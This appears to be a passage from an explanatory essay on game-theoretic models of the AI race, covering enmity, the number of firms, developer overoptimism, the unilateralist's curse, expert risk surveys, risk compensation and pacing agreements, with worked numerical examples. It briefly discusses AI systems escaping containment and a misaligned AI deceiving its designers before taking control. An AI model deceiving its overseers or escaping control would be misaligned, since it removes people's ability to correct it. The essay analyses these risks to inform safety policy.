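Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, so it is hard to say which result applies. Each new frontier model is largely an improvement on the one before, which suggests high decisiveness and favours secrecy. But a company that finishes a month behind the leader may lose very little, which would make the contest less of a race. Developers' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as its true value, because they choose their precautions based on those beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

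They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. In the revised version, the winner's safety makes up between half and all of the total, and the loser's makes up the rest. Both states then choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. The formula for each state's safety gives half the original figure if the two states' safety counts equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. This version is probably closer to the containment problem, since a system can escape from the company in second place as well as from the leader.

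### Splitting an industry among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each added team brings its own randomly drawn capability, which is why more teams sometimes make the race safer. With private information, *e* = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take large risks. But an industry can also split into more firms without gaining any engineers or chips.

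*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, with no extra talent coming in, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

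The effect of adding labs also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab races harder as others join if adding labs doesn't change the total hazard when they all do the same amount of research. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may put less into research as others join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a disaster.

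Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

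Some invented numbers make this less paradoxical. Suppose two firms each value a safe win at 60 and a disaster at −100, and whichever firm wins has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is then worth −20 on average, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces a 50 per cent chance of losing 100, because its rival builds AGI anyway, so it can expect −50. A firm that stays and wins half the time can expect −35, so both firms stay in the race.

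According to UChicago Harris, this may help explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about advanced AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation is plausible, but the model can't show that it is right, since a company that expected to profit from AGI and wanted to look responsible might say the same things.

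Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The largest AI companies would welcome that policy, which is a good reason to check how well the model fits the industry before adopting it.

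### What every competitor knows

In the basic model, even a team with "no information" that chooses a safety level of 0.2 knows that its AI has a four in five chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes as a possible refinement but leave it out.

Later models mostly keep the assumption that the danger is known. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume that the effects of safety research are known. They suggest that a cautious state would invest less in safety if it were uncertain about those effects, but being uncertain about them is different from being wrong. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can watch each other and stop at different times, but the risk of disaster is "a known function" of their technology.

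Developers in these models know the danger, so every disaster results from a risk that somebody knowingly accepted. The models can explain why a developer would weaken containment that it knows is unreliable, but they don't cover a developer that believes its containment works 90% of the time when it actually works 60% of the time.

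## What changes when developers misjudge the danger

A developer that overrates its containment will also overrate the benefit of going ahead. This mistake doesn't always change its decision. If it has no rival, it may wait anyway, and if a rival is about to finish, it might go ahead even if it judged its containment correctly.

### When a mistake changes the decision

Most developers are between those two extremes, because a rival might or might not finish first if they wait. A small calculation can illustrate these cases, using invented numbers and not drawn from any published model.

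As in the race models, a developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If it goes ahead now, it finishes first, and this is worth *p*, the chance of success it believes it has. If it waits, a rival finishes first with probability *q*, and the rival's system works safely with probability *r*. Otherwise the developer finishes first after more safety work, with a system that works safely with probability *s*′. The developer goes ahead if

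*p* > *q*(1 − *e*)*r* + (1 − *q*)*s*′

Suppose *e* is 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and *s*′ is 0.95. Going ahead is really worth 0.6, but an optimistic developer thinks it is worth 0.9.

| Chance that a rival finishes first if the developer waits | Value of waiting | Accurate developer | Optimistic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | Waits | Waits |
| 50% | 0.675 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| 90% | 0.455 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

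The optimistic developer goes ahead once the rival's chance passes about 9 per cent, and the accurate one once it passes about 64 per cent. Between those points, the optimistic developer goes ahead only because of its mistake. Above 64 per cent, correcting the mistake would change nothing, because the developer would take the gamble even if it knew the true danger.

By its own standards, the developer loses most from the mistake when the rival is least threatening. If the rival's chance is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.895 to the developer and going ahead is worth 0.6. If the rival's chance is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.62, so the developer loses almost nothing by going ahead. Everyone else still loses a lot, because going ahead carries a 40 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 14 per cent for waiting, counting disasters caused by the rival as well as the developer. The developer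 could later discover its mistake and reasonably conclude that it hadn't mattered much, even though it had nearly tripled the risk to other people.

None of this requires enmity. A developer with an enmity of zero cares only that somebody succeeds safely. If it judged its own system accurately, it would never go ahead, since even the rival's system is safer. But if it is too optimistic, it goes ahead once the rival's chance passes one in three. It believes that its own system is 90 per cent safe and the rival's only 80 per cent, so it thinks racing makes a safe outcome more likely.

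That developer goes ahead only if it underestimates its own risk more than its rival's. If it saw only a quarter of the true risk in every system, it would rate the rival's as 95 per cent safe and wait. A public-spirited developer is therefore less dangerous when it is optimistic about AI in general than when it believes it is more careful than its rival. With an enmity of 0.5, though, general optimism is enough to make the developer go ahead once the rival's chance passes about 17 per cent.

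Misjudging the rival can do the same damage as misjudging how hard the system is to contain. Suppose a developer knows that its system is only 60 per cent safe but thinks the rival has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Waiting seems to be worth 0.565, less than the 0.6 from going ahead, so the developer goes ahead even though waiting is actually worth 0.785.

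### Optimism in the basic race model

This calculation assumes the rival doesn't react, but in a race it would. The basic model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how if we assume that every team understates the probability of disaster by a fraction *b*, its optimism. At *b* = 0 the teams are accurate, and at *b* = 0.2 they estimate the risk at four fifths of its true value. Armstrong and colleagues did not include this optimism in their model, so the result is an illustration built on their work rather than one of their findings.

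In the version where no team knows any capability, there are *n* teams, a safety level of *s* and a weight of µ on skill, as before.

1. A team's AI really causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The team believes the probability is (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*), and it makes the same error about its rivals' systems. Call its believed chance of a safe result *k*, which is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*).
2. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, as before. Winning seems to be worth *ke* more than losing, so the cut brings an apparent gain of ε*ke*/µ.
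3. The cut adds ε to the true risk when the team wins, but the team sees only (1 − *b*)ε. It wins one time in *n*, so the apparent cost is (1 − *b*)ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the apparent gain equals the apparent cost, so *k* = (1 − *b*)µ/(*en*).
5. Putting this value of *k* back into its definition gives the true risk of disaster, which is 1/(1 − *b*) − µ/(*en*). If the formula gives less than 0 the risk is 0, and if it gives more than 1 the risk is 1.

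With accurate teams, this is the original formula, 1 − µ/(*en*). The next table gives the true risk for two teams at maximum enmity.

| Optimism (*b*) | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If teams that judge the danger accurately would already run some risk, an optimism of 0.2 raises that risk by 25 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. For five teams, the risk rises from 60 to 85 per cent when µ = 2, and from 80 to 100 per cent when µ = 1.

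When µ is 3, teams that judge the danger accurately take every precaution. Optimistic teams do too until *b* reaches 1/3, so their optimism can go unnoticed. Beyond that point, the risk climbs from zero to certainty by *b* = 0.6. A good safety record therefore doesn't show that the competitors judge the danger well. They might be badly mistaken and still have no reason to cut their precautions until a change in the technology makes speed matter more.

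Optimistic teams also knowingly accept more risk than accurate teams do. At *b* = 0.2 and µ = 1, accurate teams would stop cutting precautions when the risk reached 50 per cent. Optimistic teams continue until the true risk is 75 per cent, which they believe is 60, because each cut seems to them to add only four fifths of the risk it really adds. In the same decision, they knowingly accept ten extra points of risk and fail to see another fifteen.

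If only one of the two teams is optimistic, and the accurate team knows this, the optimist's safety is about 0.38 with the same numbers. The accurate team also lowers its safety, from 0.5 to about 0.46. The optimist now builds the AI 58 per cent of the time, and the overall risk rises from 50 to 59 per cent.

A model in which understating the risk by a third makes disaster certain is too stark to use as a forecast, partly because the best performer always wins. But adding luck doesn't remove the effect. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states that know they are equal face a disaster risk of 1 − 2/(*me*), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. The same change turns this into 1/(1 − *b*) − 2/(*me*), so an optimism *b* of 0.2 again adds as much as 25 percentage points.

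The assumption that *b* never changes is more questionable. A developer may discover its mistake through testing before a disaster, and ordinary security practice gives some reason to hope so. But Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it took control, since such a system would have reasons to deceive its designers. Experience can also make developers more optimistic. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with nuclear deterrence, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will always work.

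### When any one developer can act for everyone

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before he did, but their restraint didn't prevent the damage, because it took only one person who disagreed.

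Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one that overrates it most decides for all of them. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. If each bidder makes an honest guess at what a painting is worth, the buyer has usually guessed too high.

In the model, every actor wants to take the step only if it is good for everyone. Each actor estimates the step's value as the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and average zero, so no actor is biased.

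Suppose the step's harm equals one standard deviation (roughly the typical size) of those errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a single actor will misjudge the step badly enough to take it 16 per cent of the time. If *N* actors can each take it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, which is about 50 per cent with four actors, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

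Bostrom and colleagues point out that the outcome here depends only on the highest estimate in the group, not the average. Adding people usually makes the average more accurate, because errors cancel out, but it makes the highest estimate worse. The most favourable of five estimates is typically about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the most favourable of ten about 1.5.

The curse can arise without selfishness or a race. Five AI developers that all wanted to avoid a disaster could still release a dangerous system more often than not. Rivalry would make this worse, since the developer that releases the system also expects to profit.

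A single outlier can start something that the other developers consider too dangerous, and can also stop them from agreeing to wait. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same arithmetic applies when any one actor can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause only works when all five developers join, the one that values it least can prevent it.

Assuming that AI developers' errors are unbiased also understates the danger. Bostrom and colleagues, discussing who should get a vote on a risky project, note that some people are unable to carry it out only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. In AI, those people would include engineers who thought building superintelligence was too dangerous and worked on something else. The remaining developers are probably more optimistic than average. If they all overrated the step by one standard deviation, in addition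 to their individual errors, the harmful step would look neutral to the typical developer, and at least one of five would take it 97 per cent of the time.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways of applying it.

One remedy is for developers to share data and reasoning until they disagree less about the danger. If five developers compared their containment tests, the one that was about to go ahead might learn that the others had found a flaw it had missed. But sharing is slow, and people can still disagree when they have the same facts. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how one system escaped is useful to anyone who wants to help another escape. Developers in a race also have commercial reasons to keep their results secret.

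Another remedy requires no communication. An actor asks what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, since that is the only case in which its decision matters. It then acts only if its estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad steps are equally common, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation for two actors and a full one for four. With four actors, this cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from about 50 per cent to 9. A step that is as beneficial as the other is harmful still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

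It is harder to learn from others' restraint in a race. A country about to cool the planet with aerosols can notice that nineteen others could have done so and chose not to. An AI developer about to release the first system of its kind can't tell whether its rivals think the step is too dangerous or just aren't ready to take it, so it can easily read their delay as a sign that it is ahead.

The last remedy is to let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can keep its own opinion while it follows the law, an existing custom or a majority vote. They note that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because an arbitrary choice doesn't favour the optimist. Microbiologists deferred to a group in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together at the Asilomar conference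 in February 1975.

In the model, a majority vote among five actors cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. In practice, this works only if the voters obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries, four of which agree to be bound by the vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead regardless. A developer that expects to win the race has the most to gain by behaving like the fifth country.

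AI developers don't make independent errors, because they train similar systems by similar methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and rely on some of the same outside evaluators. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how far AI was speeding up the company's work. At OpenAI's invitation, METR had also investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. If METR's methods missed something, both companies could miss it too. Outsiders would find the error hard to spot, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report on its own research.

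Shared errors make the curse weaker, because five developers that all make the same mistake are no more likely to act than one. They also make the remedies weaker. The next table extends the example to five actors whose errors are partly or wholly shared. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they are identical.)

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five takes the harmful step | A majority of five approves it |
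|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

If developers all make the same errors, a vote is no better than letting one of them decide. Correlated errors reduce the danger from a single overly optimistic developer, but nobody in the group can catch a mistake that everyone has made. This seems like a good reason to pay for evaluators who use different methods, even if each is somewhat worse than the best one available.

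### Is acting alone really a problem?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters much in ordinary life, because institutions have already adapted to it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, even if most other chemists would have dropped it, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs usually overrate their ideas too, but society benefits when they try them.

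Armstrong thinks the curse is serious in three kinds of case: extreme disasters that happen too rarely for anyone to prepare properly, areas with little regulation, and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. His chemist example is a useful comparison for AI developers. A company's optimistic guess about its containment is tolerable if somebody independent will check the system before it can do serious harm. If the company makes the last check itself, its optimism directly affects the outcome.

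*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a stronger objection, that history doesn't support the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. A lot of what people now call progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so an imaginary vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

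Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good, without the same being true of science today. Neither reply settles the historical question, and the objectors may well be right about most of history. But if Ellsberg had been wrong, other people could have argued with him, prosecuted him and repaired some of the damage. The curse is most serious when nobody can undo the step, and a record made up mostly of recoverable mistakes is weak evidence about that case. Such a record is more relevant to a containment failure that a company can study and repair than to one that puts a powerful system permanently out of reach.

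### How far researchers' estimates differ

The strength of the curse depends on how much the actors' estimates vary. Nobody has published a survey of what AI companies privately believe about containing their own systems, so the closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project, which has run them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, which came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

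In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10, up from a median of 5 in the 2023 survey. The question had three versions, and of the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25. The average is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in one of AI Impacts' surveys ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

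If five developers had views drawn at random from the newest answers, the chance that at least one put the danger below 10 per cent would be about 97 per cent. With views this scattered, even a moderately sized group will almost always include somebody who finds the risk acceptable, though a low estimate doesn't by itself make a developer go ahead.

Other surveys differ in whom they asked and what they counted as a catastrophe:

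- Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible.
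- A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the results suggest they are not.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of these more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual.
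- An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The 272 experts counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction, so they could expect one within five years and still agree with the forecasters. They were also taking part in a Delphi study, in which people see one another's reasoning between rounds and revise their answers, so their estimates weren't independent. This is a practical version of Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy, but the experts still disagreed about what to worry about. When asked for their top three concerns, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8 per cent did so.

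The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as the choice of respondents. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events ought to be similar, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers are 56 years apart. If researchers' estimates of dates depend this much on wording, their estimates of the probability of extinction are probably not much more stable.

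Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a harsher criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in an existential threat. If others declined for the same reason, the survey lost some of its most sceptical respondents.

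AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers critics of the questions by pointing out that four versions got similar results in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. This is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the gap matters to anyone who wants to use the figures in a decision. A developer that believed 5 per cent when the truth was 10 would have an optimism of 0.5, which is enough to change the outcome from complete safety to certain disaster in the race model with two teams and µ = 2.

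The surveys don't show which respondents are right. A developer that shared the median estimate of 10 per cent would underestimate the danger by more than half if the true risk were 25 per cent, and would be far too cautious if it were 2 per cent. Most respondents have never seen a frontier company's internal tests. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. The few insiders whose estimates are public also disagree. SMARTmania gives estimates ranging from at least 10 per cent to about half, but the interviewees are not a representative sample.

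Asking an AI system for a second opinion on the risk doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answer of 10% was about the same as the researchers' latest median, but the models had probably learned it from published surveys of experts, so a developer that took it as confirmation would be counting the same opinion twice.

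The questions are also too broad to help a developer decide whether to release a system. They cover everything AI might ever do, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence, without isolating the chance that a system breaks out of the limits its developer has set. A researcher could think extinction very unlikely and still expect most containers to fail. The 2023 survey came somewhat closer by asking about power-seeking AI. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that it would emerge by 2043. A developer would learn more by asking several independent teams how likely a particular container is to hold a particular system for the next six months. The teams might disagree just as much, but after six months the developer would have some evidence about who was right.

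## Models in which developers can wait, learn or slow down

In the basic race model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then finds out who has won. Real developers choose again every few months. They can delay a release until they understand the system better, watch what a rival does and respond, or offer to slow down if the rival does too. Models with these options allow more restraint, because waiting can make the eventual system safer. But a developer that underestimates the danger may see no reason to wait.

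### Why the state that is behind may be the most dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most capable version that its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between the two states, which is always below 1.

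Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably good, the laggard takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up. In the basic model, by contrast, close races are the most dangerous when everyone's capability is public.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a laggard that waits has an 80 per cent chance of losing. Deploying its most capable version would win at once 40 per cent of the time, cause a disaster 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fail harmlessly, leaving the chance of losing at 80 per cent. If *e* is the laggard's enmity, its expected loss from waiting is 0.8*e*. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.1 from the risk of disaster, plus 0.4*e* from the half of cases in which nothing happens. So the laggard deploys if *e* is above 0.25.

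If that version would win only 5 per cent of the time, the laggard's enmity would have to be above 0.83 for it to gamble, so most laggards would wait. The dangerous state is one that is behind, but not hopelessly so. A state that is hopelessly behind has little to gain from a gamble, while one that has drawn level has a fair chance of winning anyway and can match the laggard's best performance with a version that it understands better.

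The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, since winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster mostly harms the state that causes it. The leader then loses that reason to hurry, but the main results still hold.

A developer that overestimates how well it can contain its AI will find the gamble more tempting. If the laggard in the example believed its risk of disaster was 5 per cent when it was really 10, it would deploy at any enmity above about 0.14.

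Stafford and colleagues call their draft preliminary, and they report the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so real states could do worse. They also had to assume that a perfectly safe level of knowledge exists, though the results were similar without that assumption. In theory, an outside country could make the race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may be better, which never raises the risk in their model.

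### How a safety improvement can raise the risk

People often use a technology more boldly when they believe it has become safer, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a technology with a 2 per cent risk of disaster or a bolder version with a 20 per cent risk, and it chooses the cautious one. Its engineers then find a fix that halves the bolder version's risk to 10 per cent. The state now finds that risk acceptable and deploys the bolder version, so a real safety improvement has raised the risk of disaster from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. If the engineers are wrong and the fix does nothing, the state still deploys the bolder version, and the risk rises to 20 per cent.

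A few more illustrative numbers show when a fix does harm. Suppose the cautious version wins 50 per cent of the time, the bolder one 70 per cent, and enmity is 0.4. Counting both disasters and defeats, the expected loss is 0.212 for the cautious version and 0.24 for the bolder one. The fix lowers the bolder version's expected loss to 0.18, so the state switches to it.

The developer would switch to the bolder version if that version's risk of disaster were below about 15 per cent. A fix that leaves the risk above that level has no effect, and one that lowers it to between 2 and 15 per cent makes a disaster more likely, because the developer then switches. To make a disaster less likely, the fix has to remove more than nine tenths of the bolder version's risk, bringing it below 2 per cent.

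If enmity were 0.6, the state would have deployed the bolder version at the start, and a working fix would have halved the risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who were holding back, than between bitter ones, who were already taking the risk. One of their calculations sets enmity at 0.3. If the riskiest version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys while one is ahead. If that chance is below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium they find has both states always using the most capable version they have.

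Stafford and colleagues use fully autonomous weapons as their real-world example. Major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Modest improvements in reliability could persuade these powers that the weapons are safe enough, even though much of the danger would remain. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they add up to a large improvement, or try to make a weaker version of the technology safer so that states prefer it.

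Containment seems especially prone to this, because a developer with a better sandbox has a reason to put a more capable system inside it or give the system more access. This is a poor argument against building better sandboxes, since a large enough improvement always helps in this model. But a developer that fully offsets a safety improvement with bolder use needs to be right about how large the improvement was.

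### When careless teams win and others copy them

The states in that model work out their best move, whereas companies often imitate competitors that are doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Each team uses one of three strategies: always follow safety procedures, always ignore them, or follow them in the first round and then copy what its opponent did in the previous one. A team that ignores the procedures moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

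In a short race, the prize for finishing first is far larger than anything a team earns along the way. Two thresholds then follow from comparing what teams earn for the time they spend:

1. Call the prize 1. Two safe teams finish together and get half each.
2. Two unsafe teams also get half each, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Each therefore earns (1 − *p*)*s*/2.
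3. Both teams are better off being safe if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
4. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the safe team gets nothing and the unsafe team earns (1 − *p*)*s*.
5. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe earns more only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because unsafe teams win whenever they meet safe ones. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Above 78 per cent, unsafe teams lose so often that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues calculate that the teams do better by taking the risk.

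With more than two teams in each race, the dilemma zone expands until safety does not spread by itself at any level of risk. A single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones, and a larger race is more likely to include an unsafe team.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and the advice to regulators reverses. Safe teams do well, but Han and colleagues find that in the dilemma zone the teams would earn more if they took more risks. A regulator therefore has to know how soon the race will end, which is one of the things people disagree about most.

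Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the teams, so their figure of 33 per cent is not an acceptable risk of disaster. In their main model, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. In an extension it also hurts the other teams, but the thresholds for a short race stay the same. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. Counting it would make safety the better choice for society at a much lower risk of disaster.

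The teams in this model compare average earnings, which include the losses from disasters, rather than estimating the danger. But a real company sees only a few rivals over a few years. If three rivals have cut corners on safety and none has had a disaster yet, copying them looks better than it is. So imitation can lead a company to take the same risks as one that underestimates the danger, even if nobody there has estimated it.

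### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would agree to slow down without a government making them. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never start again. In the newer model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because a system that is already too capable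 stays dangerous until safety work catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Pacing means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, and α is larger than β. For two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, the choice between racing and pacing together comes down to growth and survival:

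1. If both race, their profits grow at α − β.
2. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), with no danger.
3. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate.
4. Racing also exposes both firms to the hazard, which reduces expected future profits at the hazard rate, because the firms become less and less likely to have survived.
5. So pacing together is at least as good as racing together if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

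If the hazard changes as the firms advance, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the changing one.

Suppose time is in years, *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Profits grow at 20 per cent a year if both firms race and 10 per cent if both pace. The difference is ten percentage points, so the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1 a year. If the hazard is lower, pacing can't last, because either firm would earn more by racing, whatever its rival did.

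A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a firm whose rival always races. Such a firm gives up its own growth when it slows down and gets nothing in return, so it loses more by slowing than it would if the rival slowed too. If the hazard is above this cutoff, which is 0.25 in the example, a firm with a lead would rather pause for a while than keep racing, so both firms racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

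Between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A credible promise or a public agreement could therefore change the outcome without changing anybody's profits. The firms could also pace under the threat that once either one races, both will race forever.

Pacing has limits even when the hazard is high. If the firms are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety work to catch up takes too long, and the leader prefers to keep racing. The firms in the model also care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to society. The model has only two firms, and a larger industry might behave differently, since Gan finds that each added lab can bring a hazard of its own.

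### Pacing with a wrong estimate of the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, so any conclusion about what happens when the firms misjudge it is an inference from the formulas, not one of the paper's results.

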